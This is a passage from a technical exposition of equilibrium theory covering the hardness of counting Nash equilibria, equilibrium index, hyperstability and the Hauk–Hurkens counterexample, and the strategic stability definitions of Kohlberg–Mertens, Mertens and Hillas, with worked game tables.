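- Literals, variables and clauses pay −2 against anything that is not a literal.

Suppose both players choose the n literals of a satisfying assignment with probability 1/n each. Both get 1, and neither can get more by deviating. Switching to a variable, for instance, gives (2 − n)/n + 2(n − 1)/n = 1. If the assignment failed to satisfy some clause, a player could get 2 by switching to that clause. Similarly, when both players choose only literals, if one gives a variable's two literals a total probability below 1/n, the other can get more than 1 by switching to that variable, and a player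 getting less than 1 can do better by switching to f. The only equilibrium not of this form is (f, f).

The number of equilibria is therefore the number of satisfying assignments plus one. Each equilibrium is an isolated point, so this is also the number of components. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. So counting equilibria or components is also #P-hard, even in symmetric two-player games.

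The total can be even, so these games cannot all be nondegenerate. Every equilibrium that comes from a satisfying assignment has index 0. To see this, suppose f gives a payoff of 1 + ε instead of 1. If neither player chooses f, their payoffs sum to at most 2, so at least one player gets at most 1 on average and would do better with f. The only equilibrium left is (f, f). It is strict, so it is also the only equilibrium of every generic game close enough to this one. With no clauses, every assignment is satisfying, so a game with 3n + 1 strategies per player has 2ⁿ + 1 components, while a nearby generic game has one equilibrium.

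Even deciding whether the number of equilibria is odd can be hard. A nondegenerate game always has an odd number, but *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) proves that the question is ⊕P-hard for symmetric two-player games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1. It is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has an odd number of satisfying assignments. Checking that a game is nondegenerate is also hard, because deciding whether a game is degenerate is NP-complete.

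Nondegeneracy does not make counting easy either. This follows from a type of reduction found in 2026. The standard proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete turns a graph made of lines and cycles into a game, but does not preserve the number of solutions. Chen, Deng and Teng asked in 2009 whether a reduction could preserve it. Abheek Ghosh, Paul Goldberg and Alexandros Hollender found one that does, in which each end of a line other than the given start corresponds to exactly one equilibrium. Kontogiannis and colleagues independently found the reduction described in the previous section, which does the same and always produces a nondegenerate game.

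To count satisfying assignments this way, we create two nodes for each assignment and draw an arrow from one to the other if the assignment satisfies the formula. We also add the given start, with an arrow to another new node. If s assignments satisfy the formula, the graph has s + 1 sinks and s starts besides the given one. The resulting nondegenerate game has 2s + 1 equilibria, so counting them gives s.

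## Testing whether a component survives changes in payoffs

The payoffs in a model are rarely exact, so a prediction should survive small errors in them. A component with a nonzero index always survives such errors. For a component with index 0, survival can depend on whether one may add duplicate strategies before changing the payoffs.

### Essential and hyperstable sets

Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he defined essential equilibria in 1962, and Jiang extended the definition to sets in 1963. Kohlberg and Mertens strengthened the property in 1986 by also allowing duplicate strategies, and called the result hyperstability. Let C be a closed set of equilibria of a game G, and say that two games with the same strategies are within δ of each other if no payoff differs by more than δ.

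- C is essential if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every game within δ of G has an equilibrium within ε of C.
- C is hyperstable if for every equivalent game G′ and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every game within δ of G′ has an equilibrium whose translation is within ε of C.
- C is uniformly hyperstable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every equivalent game G′, every game within δ of G′ has an equilibrium whose translation is within ε of C.

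The last two definitions differ only in the order of the quantifiers. Hyperstability lets δ depend on the equivalent game, so δ may shrink towards zero as one adds duplicates, whereas uniform hyperstability requires a single δ that works for all equivalent games. Kohlberg and Mertens also require a hyperstable set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller closed set within it has the property.

A simple game shows why duplicates matter. Suppose player 1 has only one strategy and player 2 gets 0 from both ℓ and r. Every mixture of ℓ and r is an equilibrium. The set of the two pure equilibria is essential, because ℓ or r is still a best choice after any change in the payoffs. Now add the equal mixture of ℓ and r as a third pure strategy, m. Any bonus to m's payoff, however small, makes m the only equilibrium. In the original game, m corresponds to the midpoint of the segment, far from both ends,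 so the two-point set is not hyperstable. The same construction works for any other mixture, so only the whole segment is hyperstable.

Kohlberg and Mertens showed that every hyperstable component contains a proper equilibrium. In this refinement, introduced by Roger Myerson, players may make mistakes but make worse mistakes far less often. A proper equilibrium gives a sequential equilibrium in every game tree with the same strategic form, so a hyperstable component satisfies backward induction in all of them.

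### Why a nonzero index is enough

In *Characterization of Hyperstability*, Govindan and Wilson prove that every component with a nonzero index is uniformly hyperstable. They start with a neighbourhood of the component that contains no other equilibria, even on its boundary. At every profile on the boundary, at least one player can gain by deviating. The largest such gain varies continuously along the boundary, so it has a positive minimum ρ.

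If every payoff changes by less than ρ/2, every expected payoff also changes by less than ρ/2. The gain from a deviation is the difference between two expected payoffs, so it changes by less than ρ, and at every boundary profile some player can still gain by deviating. So no equilibrium can cross the boundary as the payoffs change, and if the component has a nonzero index, the changed game still has an equilibrium inside the boundary.

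Adding duplicate strategies does not affect this argument. A profile of an equivalent game gives the same payoffs as its translation into the original game, and players can still make all the original deviations, so ρ does not change. The index does not change either, so the same bound holds for every equivalent game.

We can work out such a bound for the equilibrium (L, ℓ) of the entry game. We use the neighbourhood of all profiles in which player 1 plays L with probability above 1/2 and player 2 plays ℓ with probability above 5/6. The smallest gain on its boundary occurs where player 1 plays L with probability 3/4 and Out with probability 1/4, and player 2 plays ℓ with probability 5/6. There, player 1 could gain 1/8 by always playing L, and player 2 could gain 1/8 by always playing ℓ. So if every payoff changes by less than 1/16, the game keeps an equilibrium in this neighbourhood, whatever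 duplicates we add.

In the original game, (L, ℓ) itself remains an equilibrium until payoffs change by more than 1/2. But suppose we add a duplicate strategy that plays L with probability 0.99 and Out with probability 0.01. It gives player 1 a payoff of 2.99 against ℓ, so a bonus slightly above 0.01 makes it better than L. The equilibrium then moves to the duplicate, whose translation is close to L but not equal to it.

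### An essential component with index 0

In many games, a small payoff change removes a component with index 0. In the entry game, a bonus for ℓ after Out removes the segment. A similar change removes the component in van Damme's game from the second section, in which player 1 can stay out or play U or D and player 2 chooses among ℓ, c and r. Suppose player 2 gets a small bonus for both ℓ and r after Out. Near the component, player 1 is willing to play U only if player 2 plays c with probability about 1/3, and D only if that probability is about 2/3, so player 1 never uses both. Player 2 then prefers ℓ to c if player 1 sometimes plays U, r to c if player 1 sometimes plays D, and either to c if player 1 always stays out. Player 2 therefore never plays c, but player 1 would not stay out if c were never played, so no equilibrium remains near the component.

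Govindan and Wilson conjectured in the 1990s that a component is essential exactly when its index is not zero. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, refuted this with the following outside option game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| T | 5, 4 | −15, 0 | −11, 2 |
| M | −23, 0 | −1, 8 | 3, 1 |
| B | −1, 2 | −21, −2 | 1, 3 |

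The equilibrium (T, L) is strict, so its index is +1. The game that follows entry has four other equilibria, but they all give player 1 a negative payoff, so player 1 would rather stay out. The equilibria in which player 1 plays Out therefore form the only other component, and its index is 0.

Player 1 is willing to stay out if T, M and B each give a payoff of at most 0. The mixtures of player 2 that meet this condition form a hexagon with vertices P1 to P6. This hexagon is the triangle of all mixtures with the corners around L and R cut off.

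The payoff changes that matter are those to player 2's payoffs after Out, because these payoffs are tied. Let p be the small amount by which L now pays more than C after Out, and q the amount by which R pays more than C. Either can be negative. The new game can have an equilibrium at or close to each vertex, under these conditions:

| Vertex | Player 2's probabilities of L, C, R | Player 1 uses | Condition | Index |
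|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | Out, T | p ≤ 0 and q ≤ p/2 | −1 |
| P2 | 11/16, 0, 5/16 | Out, T | q ≥ p and q ≥ p/2 | −1 |
| P3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | Out, B | q ≤ p and q ≤ 5p/4 | −1 |
| P4 | 31/282, 10/282, 241/282 | Out, M, B | q ≤ 7p/8 and q ≤ 5p/4 | +1 |
| P5 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | Out, M | q ≥ 0 and q ≥ 7p/8 | +1 |
| P6 | 0, 1, 0 | Out | p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0 | +1 |

The conditions come from player 2's indifference. At P3, for example, player 1 is indifferent between Out and B. Suppose the probability of B is b times that of Out. Apart from a common factor, player 2 then gets 2b + p from L and 3b + q from R, which are equal if b = p − q. Since b cannot be negative, q ≤ p. C gives player 2 −2b, which is no better than L if q ≤ 5p/4.

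At least one equilibrium always remains. There is one at P6 if C has the highest payoff after Out, at P2 if R does, and at P3 if L does. The component is therefore essential, and so is the set {P2, P3, P6}. Hauk and Hurkens also find three other minimal essential sets, {P1, P2, P3}, {P3, P5, P6} and {P4, P5, P6}.

The component's index is 0 because the indices of the equilibria near it cancel. For most values of p and q, there is one equilibrium with index −1 and one with index +1. If p is negative and q is below 5p/4, there are two of each.

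We can picture (p, q) as an arrow. The arrows that satisfy the conditions turn clockwise through slightly more than a full circle from P1 to P3, then turn back by the same amount from P4 to P6. The net rotation is zero, but every direction occurs along the way, so no payoff change removes all the equilibria.

### Removing the component with one duplicate

Hauk and Hurkens then add a duplicate strategy z for player 2, which plays L with probability 61/81 and C with probability 20/81, and give it a small bonus ε after Out. Player 2's payoffs are now as follows, with those of z rounded to two decimals:

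| | L | C | R | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 0 | 0 | 0 | ε |
| T | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.01 |
| M | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1.98 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 3 | 1.01 |

Each of the original strategies is now worth using only if player 1 sometimes enters in a particular way:

- R requires B, because z is better than R against everything else.
- C requires M, because z is better than C against everything else.
- L requires T, because an equal mixture of z and R is better than L against everything else. The margin is small against B, where the mixture pays about 2.006 and L pays 2.

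In any equilibrium near the component, player 1 still plays Out with positive probability. Each of T, M and B therefore gives player 1 an expected payoff of at most 0, and exactly 0 if player 1 plays it with positive probability.

Suppose player 1 uses T. The mixtures against which T gives a payoff of 0 and M and B give at most 0 lie between P1 and P2. M and B both give less than 0 there, so player 1 uses only Out and T, and player 2 therefore uses neither C nor R. But T gives 5 against L and 5/81 against z, so its payoff cannot be 0, and player 1 cannot use T.

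Now suppose player 1 does not use T, so player 2 does not use L. If player 2 did not use R either, only C and z would remain, and M and B yield less than 0 against those. Player 1 would then stay out for certain and player 2 would choose z, but T yields 5/81 against z, so player 1 would do better by switching to T. Player 2 must therefore use R, so player 1 must use B.

Player 2 must also use C, because any mixture of R and z that gives B a payoff of 0 gives M a payoff above 0. Player 1 therefore uses M as well. M and B both have a payoff of 0 only at P4, where L is 3.1 times as likely as C. Since player 2 plays L only as part of z, L can be at most 61/20 = 3.05 times as likely as C, so player 2 cannot play P4.

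No equilibrium remains near the component, however small ε is. The component is essential but not hyperstable, which also contradicts a published claim by Ritzberger and Weibull that every essential set contains a hyperstable one. In z, L has to be more than 3 times as likely as C for T's payoff to exceed 0, and less than 3.1 times as likely for P4 to stay out of reach.

The duplicate z helps because it lets player 2's incentives vary with the mixture. The payoff after Out can be drawn as the height of a surface over the triangle of player 2's mixtures. Bonuses for L, C and R can only tilt this surface, which stays flat and so has the same slope everywhere. A bonus for z adds a ridge from z to R, and the slope differs on the two sides of the ridge.

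One duplicate strategy may not always be enough for a small perturbation to remove all equilibria near a component of index 0. Govindan and Wilson give another game, in which player 1 chooses Out, T, M or B and player 2 chooses L, C or R. Out always pays both players 0. Player 1's payoffs against L, C and R are (1, −3, −3) from T, (−2, −1, 1) from M and (−1, −2, 1) from B. Player 2 gets 1 for answering T with L, M with C or B with R, and 0 otherwise. The Out component has index 0, but in their numerical experiments with one duplicate, every small perturbation still had equilibria near the component, usually two or four.

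Two duplicates remove the component. The first plays L, C and R with probabilities 0.7525, 0.245 and 0.0025, which puts it just outside the component. The second plays them with probabilities 0.497, 0.497 and 0.006 and lies inside it. Both receive a small bonus, which is larger for the first. This finding is less certain than the result for Hauk and Hurkens's game, because nobody has proved that a single duplicate cannot work.

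### What replaced the conjecture

*Characterization of Hyperstability*, a 2004 working paper, contains the corrected theorem that a component is uniformly hyperstable if and only if its index is not zero. Govindan and Wilson, who call such components simply "hyperstable", published the theorem in 2005. It holds for every finite game, with any number of players.

The proof that a component with index 0 fails the test constructs the duplicates and the payoff changes explicitly:

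1. Since the index is 0, there is a continuous function that assigns an almost-best reply to every profile and has no fixed point near the component.
2. Govindan and Wilson translate this function into small bonuses that depend on the profile. No profile near the component is an equilibrium of the game with that profile's bonuses.
3. Payoffs in a game are linear in each player's probabilities, so they cannot follow these bonuses exactly. Govindan and Wilson therefore divide each player's mixed strategies into small cells and add the corners of the cells as duplicates. Interpolating between the corners of a small cell approximates the bonuses well.
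4. A tiny charge for each duplicate makes players mix only corners of the same cell.

For example, suppose a player has two original strategies, and the corners play the second with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Let their charges be 1, 0 and 1, in some tiny unit. The player can play the second strategy with probability 1/4 by mixing the corners at 0 and 1/2 equally, for an expected charge of 1/2. Mixing the corners at 0 and 1 in the ratio 3 to 1 gives the same probability but an expected charge of 1.

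The function in step 1 can also make a player's reply depend on that player's own strategy, but a best reply in a game depends only on the other players' strategies. Govindan and Wilson therefore have each player also name a strategy for the next player, which has no effect on payoffs. A player's reply can then depend on the strategy the previous player named for them instead of on their own.

A smaller bound on the payoff changes requires smaller cells and hence more duplicates, so the proof uses a different equivalent game for each δ. This shows that no single δ works for all equivalent games, but it does not rule out a component with index 0 that has a positive δ in each of them. In Hauk and Hurkens's game, by contrast, the single duplicate z works for every ε.

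Hauk and Hurkens left open whether a component with index 0 can be essential in every equivalent game. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* proves that, in two-player game trees with generic payoffs, every component with index 0 has an equivalent game in which arbitrarily small payoff changes can remove it. A component in these trees is therefore hyperstable if and only if its index is not zero.

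The entry game needs no duplicate, but only a change to the strategic form can remove the segment, because changing the payoffs at the endings of the tree cannot break player 2's tie. The theorem thus starts from generic trees but allows changes that no payoffs in the original tree could produce.

For more than two players, a nonzero index still implies hyperstability, and index 0 still rules out uniform hyperstability. Neither theorem determines whether a component with index 0 can be hyperstable in game trees with more than two players or in arbitrary strategic forms.

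### O'Neill's theorem for games

These theorems concern whether any equilibrium remains near a component. Barrett O'Neill proved a much more detailed result for fixed points of general maps in 1953. If finitely many points in a component of fixed points are assigned integers that sum to the component's index, there are maps arbitrarily close to the original whose only fixed points near the component are these points, with the assigned integers as their indices.

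Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023) prove a version of O'Neill's theorem for equilibria in *O'Neill's Theorem for Games*. For every ε > 0, the components of a game have disjoint neighbourhoods for which the following holds. Suppose one chooses finitely many completely mixed profiles in these neighbourhoods and assigns each +1 or −1, so that the numbers in each neighbourhood sum to the index of its component. Then one can add duplicate strategies and change payoffs by at most ε so that the new game's equilibria correspond one-to-one to the chosen profiles. Each equilibrium has the assigned index and, translated back into the original strategies, equals its profile. If a component has index 0, one can choose no profiles in its neighbourhood, which gives Govindan and Wilson's result.

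Govindan and colleagues illustrate the idea with Kohlberg and Mertens's loop game, whose only component is a loop of six segments with index +1. On one of these segments, player 2 plays ℓ and player 1 mixes t and b. To make the midpoint of this segment the only equilibrium, we add a copy ℓ′ of ℓ and change the payoffs slightly:

| | ℓ | ℓ′ |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1 + ε, 1 | 1, 1 + ε |
| b | 1, −1 + ε | 1 + ε, −1 |

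We also give player 1 an extra ε for playing t against c or r, and player 2 an extra ε for playing ℓ′ against m. Then t is strictly better than m, and an equal mixture of ℓ and ℓ′ is strictly better than c or r, so only the four combinations in the table remain. Player 1 wants to match t with ℓ and b with ℓ′, while player 2 wants the opposite, so the only equilibrium has both players mixing equally. Since ℓ′ is a copy of ℓ, this equilibrium corresponds to the midpoint of the segment.

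We can select other points by changing the bonuses. If player 2's bonus for ℓ′ against t is 2ε instead of ε, player 2 is indifferent only when player 1 plays t with probability 1/3, which makes that point the only equilibrium.

With other bonuses, the midpoint can have index −1. Suppose both players get an extra ε when t is played against ℓ or b against ℓ′. Both players now want the same matches, so there are two strict equilibria, (t, ℓ) and (b, ℓ′), each with index +1, and a mixed equilibrium with index −1. The strict equilibria correspond to the ends of the segment and the mixed one to its midpoint.

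Testing a component by changing payoffs in equivalent games gives no reason to prefer one of its points to another. Suppose a component has nonzero index d, and a closed set S omits part of it. We can choose |d| profiles near the omitted part and change the payoffs of an equivalent game so that these profiles become equilibria whose indices all have the sign of d, and no equilibrium remains near the part of the component in S. Any closed set that survives all such changes must therefore contain an entire component with nonzero index.

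This result allows payoff changes that favour otherwise dominated strategies, so it does not distinguish inadmissible equilibria from admissible ones. A criterion that selects points or smaller sets has to restrict the changes or use another consideration.

The theorem for games allows only the indices +1 and −1, while O'Neill's allows any integer. Pahl suggests that the theorem for games could be extended, since he proved that a single equilibrium of a three-player game can have any index.

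### Isolated equilibria that payoff changes can remove

For some isolated equilibria, an index of 0 is enough to show that a small payoff change can remove them, even if no duplicate strategies are added. Pahl proves that an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium is essential if and only if its index is not zero, provided that the rank of the Jacobian of the indifference conditions is full or one less than full.

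The conditions then reduce to one equation in one unknown, as they did in the game by E. Solan and O. N. Solan. The result differs from that in Hauk and Hurkens's game because of the number of dimensions. In one dimension, a function that turns back at zero reaches only one side of it, so some shifts remove the solution. In two dimensions, a map can go all the way around zero and back, so it reaches every direction even though its net rotation is zero.

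Pahl's result does not cover equilibria at which the Jacobian loses two or more ranks.

### The case for index +1

Testing a component against payoff changes cannot show whether its index is positive or negative. In a generic game, every equilibrium has index +1 or −1 and is therefore essential, including the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game. Several theorists want a stricter test that selects only equilibria with index +1.

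Myerson proposed in the 1990s that some equilibria are sustainable in a culturally familiar game, while others, such as the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, are not. Josef Hofbauer gave a precise definition in 2003, under which an equilibrium is sustainable if adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it can produce a game in which it is the only equilibrium. The Hofbauer–Myerson conjecture is that an equilibrium of a generic game is sustainable exactly when its index is +1.

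An equilibrium with index −1 cannot be sustainable, because adding or removing inferior replies does not change its index, and a game's only equilibrium has index +1. Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020), in *On Sustainable Equilibria*, proved the converse, that an equilibrium with index +1 is sustainable. They also showed that only components with a positive index can be sustainable.

If a component has a positive index, at least one equilibrium near it has index +1 after any small generic change in payoffs, because the indices of the nearby equilibria have a positive sum. If a component has a negative index, then by O'Neill's theorem for games there is an equivalent game and a small change to its payoffs after which all equilibria near the component have index −1.

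Du gives another argument, based on how players might adjust their strategies over time. In symmetric two-player games, Du considers adjustment processes that never move strategies in a direction that lowers the expected payoff. An equilibrium is learnable if play returns to it after a small disturbance under at least one such process. A 2003 theorem by Demichelis and Ritzberger implies that in generic games, learnable equilibria have index +1. Du proves the converse for generic symmetric two-player games. Learnability therefore rules out almost half the equilibria of a generic game with many equilibria.

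In *The Index +1 Principle*, McLennan (2016) argues that, in economics generally, only equilibria with index +1 matter empirically, because any equilibrium that is stable under a natural adjustment process has index +1. This is a reason to reject equilibria with other indices, but it does not show that every equilibrium with index +1 is a good prediction.

Du gives an example of an equilibrium that has index +1 but is not learnable. Two players each choose one of three options, and each gets 2 if they match and 1 otherwise. In the equilibrium, both mix all three options equally. It is not learnable because every process in Du's class raises the probability of matching, which is higher at the pure equilibria than at this one.

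The game is not generic, and by Du's theorem small payoff changes can make the mixed equilibrium learnable. Du's process combines movement that raises payoffs with sideways movement that leaves them unchanged. The payoff-raising movement drives play away from the equilibrium, so the sideways movement has to be strong enough to bring it back. If the payoff change makes the two off-diagonal entries of Du's 2 × 2 matrix of payoff differences differ by 0.01, the sideways movement has to be about 400 times as strong as the payoff-raising movement, so players would have to adjust in a very unusual way to settle on this equilibrium.

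## Choosing a stable set inside a component

A set that survives payoff changes in every equivalent game can include inadmissible equilibria. In the following game, player 1 always plays T, player 2 never plays c, and every mixture of ℓ and r gives an equilibrium:

| | ℓ | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Strategy ℓ weakly dominates r, because it gives player 2 the same payoff against T and a higher one against B. But a small increase in player 2's payoff at (T, r) makes (T, r) the only equilibrium, so every hyperstable set contains (T, r). To exclude equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies, Kohlberg and Mertens turned to a smaller class of changes, perturbations of strategies.

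### Fully stable and Kohlberg–Mertens stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens proposed two definitions, which Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, restate as follows:

- A fully stable set has an equilibrium nearby whenever each player must choose from a polytope of completely mixed strategies that is close enough to the set of all mixed strategies.
- A Kohlberg–Mertens stable set has an equilibrium nearby after every small tremble. A tremble replaces each pure strategy s of player i with (1 − δᵢ)s + δᵢηᵢ, where δᵢ is small and ηᵢ is a completely mixed strategy that is the same for every s.

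Both kinds of set must be closed and minimal, and the property must hold in every equivalent game.

Fully stable sets can still contain dominated strategies. In the game above, suppose player 1 must play B with probability at least ε, and player 2 must choose from a triangle with these corners:

| Corner | ℓ | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near ℓ | 1 − 3δ | δ | 2δ |
| Near r | δ | 1 − 2δ | δ |
| Near c | δ | δ | 1 − 2δ |

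The corner near ℓ has a higher probability of the bad strategy c than the corner near r, which lowers player 2's payoff by about δ. The advantage of ℓ over r against B is only about ε. If ε is smaller than δ, player 2 chooses the corner near r, and the only equilibrium is close to (T, r). Every fully stable set must therefore contain (T, r).

A tremble cannot do this, because it adds the same probability of c to both ℓ and r. Player 2 then prefers ℓ whenever B has positive probability, so (T, ℓ) is the only Kohlberg–Mertens stable set. In general, minimality ensures that every equilibrium in such a set is a limit of equilibria of games with trembles, and these limits are admissible.

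Every hyperstable set contains a fully stable set, which contains a Kohlberg–Mertens stable set. A fully stable set also contains a proper equilibrium, so it satisfies backward induction in every game tree with the same strategic form. Kohlberg–Mertens stable sets satisfy existence, invariance, admissibility and iterated dominance, but can fail backward induction and connectedness.

In the entry game, strategic stability gives the same answer as iterated dominance. If a tremble makes L more than three times as likely as R, player 2 prefers ℓ after entry, and player 1 then prefers L to staying out. No equilibrium remains near the segment of equilibria where player 1 stays out, so the only stable set is (L, ℓ).

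### Stable sets in separate pieces

A small game shows how a minimal stable set can combine points from different components:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| B | 2, 1 | 5, 0 |
| C | 5, 0 | 2, 1 |
| D | 6, 0 | 0, 0 |

As the probability y of ℓ rises from 0 to 1, player 1's best reply changes from A to B at 1/3, to C at 1/2 and to D at 2/3. Player 2 prefers ℓ if B is more likely than C, prefers r if C is more likely, and is otherwise indifferent. The equilibria form three components: one where player 1 plays A and y ≤ 1/3, one where player 1 plays D and y ≥ 2/3, and an isolated equilibrium where player 1 mixes B and C equally and y = 1/2.

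If a tremble makes C more likely than B, there is an equilibrium near (A, r) but none near the component with D. If it makes B more likely, there is one near (D, ℓ) but none near the component with A. Every tremble therefore leaves an equilibrium near at least one of these two points, but neither point is enough alone, so together they form a Kohlberg–Mertens stable set.

This set contains no proper equilibrium. At (A, r), B gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and C gives only 2, so in a proper equilibrium player 1 would play C by mistake much less often than B. Player 2 would then prefer ℓ, which rules out (A, r). The same argument with the roles reversed rules out (D, ℓ). The only proper equilibrium is the isolated one, where player 1 gets 3.5 instead of 6.

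Kohlberg and Mertens presented a three-player example, due to Faruk Gul, in which a stable set also fails backward induction. One of the game's minimal stable sets contains a point from each of two components, but no point in the set gives the payoffs of the unique sequential equilibrium.

Pieces can also be missing within a single component. In a game by Hillas and colleagues, player 1 chooses T or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses W, C or E. Player 3 gets 1 from W and 0 from C or E. Player 1 gets 1 at (T, L) and (B, R), whatever player 3 chooses, and otherwise 0. Player 2 gets 1 at (B, L, C) and (T, R, E), and otherwise 0.

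Player 3 chooses W except by mistake, so player 2's preferences depend only on the probabilities e(C) and e(E) of those mistakes. Player 2 is indifferent when player 1 plays T with probability e(C)/(e(C) + e(E)), and player 1 is indifferent when player 2 mixes equally. As the ratio of e(C) to e(E) varies, player 1's probability of T takes every value between 0 and 1, so the stable set must contain this segment. If one mistake is so rare that player 1's own trembles outweigh it, the equilibrium moves to (B, R) or (T, L).

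The only Kohlberg–Mertens stable set therefore consists of the segment and these two separate points. It is infinite, unlike the stable sets of two-player games. It omits the equilibria in which player 1 plays B and player 2 plays L with probability between 0 and 1/2, and those in which player 1 plays T and player 2 plays L with probability between 1/2 and 1. Adding them joins the three pieces into a single path, which is the unique stable set under both Mertens's definition and Hillas's.

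### Mertens's definition

Mertens published his reformulation of stability in two parts, in 1989 and 1991. Both the original definition and the reformulation use the graph that pairs each small tremble with the equilibria of the resulting perturbed game. Kohlberg and Mertens require only that the part of this graph near a stable set include an equilibrium for every small tremble. Mertens also requires this part to be connected, and its projection to the space of trembles must still cover that space after any continuous deformation that leaves the projection unchanged over the boundary.

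In the game with A, B, C and D, the part of the graph near the component with A fails this test. If a tremble makes C more likely than B, there are two equilibria near the component. One is close to (A, r). In the other, y is about 1/3, and player 1 plays B just often enough to make B as likely as C. If the tremble makes B more likely than C, there are no equilibria near the component. The graph thus covers part of the floor with two layers that meet in a fold, and one can pull the fold back to the edge. The same happens near the component with D. Only the isolated equilibrium is stable in Mertens's sense.

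This stronger form of covering guarantees backward induction. Suppose a continuous function g assigns a tremble to every point in the relevant part of the graph. Mertens's condition implies that some point lies above exactly the tremble that g assigns to it. If g makes worse mistakes much less likely, this point is approximately a proper equilibrium. Near (A, r), such a g would make B more likely than C. But equilibria exist there only for trembles that make B no more likely than C, so no point there lies above the tremble that g assigns to it.

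In the notation of Govindan and Wilson, T_ε contains all vectors δτ, where 0 ≤ δ ≤ ε and τ is a profile of mixed strategies. In the game perturbed by η = δτ, each player must play every pure strategy with at least the probability given by η. Let E be the set of all pairs (η, σ) such that σ is an equilibrium of the game perturbed by η. A set Σ* is stable if E has a closed subset X with three properties:

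1. Σ* consists of all σ for which (0, σ) is in X.
2. However small a neighbourhood of these points one takes in X, the part above the interior of the floor has a connected piece whose closure contains all points of X close enough to them.
3. The projection from X to the trembles, restricted to T_ε, is essential in Čech cohomology with rational coefficients.

The third property means roughly that the signed count of equilibria in X is the same nonzero number for every generic tremble in the interior. A condition that only rules out deformations to the edge would still guarantee a proper equilibrium, but not invariance to duplicate strategies. The choice of coefficients also matters. Counting modulo 2, for example, would reject a set whose total is 2, and Govindan and Wilson see no intuitive reason to reject such a set.

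Mertens's stable sets satisfy all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements, but Govindan and Wilson say that checking the definition in applications is "a forbidding task". They suggest first narrowing the candidates with invariance, iterated dominance and forward induction, then considering only connected sets of admissible equilibria, and finally testing these sets with trembles chosen for the game.

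### Hillas's definition

In 1990 John Hillas proposed a different repair, which perturbs the best replies themselves. A perturbation assigns to each profile a set of replies close to the set of best replies to that profile. Every sufficiently small perturbation must have a fixed point near the stable set.

If ℓ and r are both best replies to a profile, a perturbation counts as close only if the perturbed set of best replies contains replies close to each of them. Trembles satisfy this condition because they shrink the set of available strategies without changing how a player ranks them. A small bonus for r does not, because it breaks the tie and removes ℓ from the best replies. Hillas's definition therefore allows perturbations other than trembles while still excluding the payoff changes that favour dominated strategies.

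It also satisfies all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements. *On the Relation Among Some Definitions of Strategic Stability* shows that Hillas's stability requirement is weaker than those in Mertens's definitions, and corrects several of Hillas's proofs. Every Mertens stable set contains a Hillas stable set, so an outcome that passes Mertens's test also passes Hillas's.

### How many stable sets a game has

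A game always has at least one stable set under each of these definitions, but the number of stable sets need not equal the number of components. The game with A, B, C and D has three components and five Kohlberg–Mertens stable sets. One is the isolated equilibrium. Each of the other four consists of one end of the segment with A and one end of the segment with D, because either end of a segment survives the same trembles as the whole segment.

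Some games have infinitely many stable sets. Suppose player 1 has only one strategy and player 2 chooses between ℓ and r. Player 2 gets 0 from either choice, while player 1 gets 1 if player 2 plays ℓ and 0 otherwise. Player 2 remains indifferent under every tremble, so each mixture of ℓ and r is a stable set by itself, under both Kohlberg and Mertens's definition and Mertens's own.

A generic game tree has finitely many Mertens stable sets, if equivalent strategies are treated as the same. Govindan and Wilson prove this by showing that the space of equilibria, taken together with the beliefs that support them, splits into finitely many pieces and that every stable set comes from one of these pieces. With two players, the stable sets are connected components of the set of perfect equilibria.

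*On the computation of stable sets for bimatrix games* (Vermeulen and Jansen, 2005) shows how to compute a special type of Mertens stable set for two-player games. The method treats the perturbations as restrictions on the available strategies and needs only linear optimisation and finite enumeration.

### Stable sets in a component with index 0

Van Damme's outside option game, introduced in the second section, has two Mertens stable sets inside a component that small payoff changes can remove:

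| | ℓ | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Let u and d be the probabilities that a tremble gives to U and D. Compared with the payoffs after Out, player 2 then gets 3u from ℓ, 2u + 2d from c and 3d from r. Player 2 is indifferent between ℓ and c if u = 2d, and between c and r if d = 2u. If a tremble does not have the required ratio, player 1 can restore it by playing U or D a little more often, provided that this strategy pays as much as Out. There are four points where this works:

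| Point | Player 2's probabilities of ℓ, c, r | Player 1 adds | Trembles | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | U | u ≤ 2d | −1 |
| V2 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | D | u ≥ 2d | −1 |
| V3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | U | d ≥ 2u | +1 |
| V4 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | D | d ≤ 2u | +1 |

The indices follow from the rule for equilibria in which each player mixes two strategies. V1 and V2 together cover all trembles, as do V3 and V4. These pairs are the two Kohlberg–Mertens stable sets listed by Hauk and Hurkens, who swap which point in each pair goes with which trembles. V1 and V4 together also cover all trembles, so they form a third stable set, with its points on opposite sides of the component.

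The Mertens stable sets are the segments from V1 to V2 and from V3 to V4. As u passes 2d, the equilibrium moves along the first segment from V1 to V2, so a connected layer of equilibria lies above all the trembles. The second segment gives another such layer with the opposite sign. This agrees with Hillas and Kohlberg's suspicion that the indices of the two sides cancel in the component as a whole.

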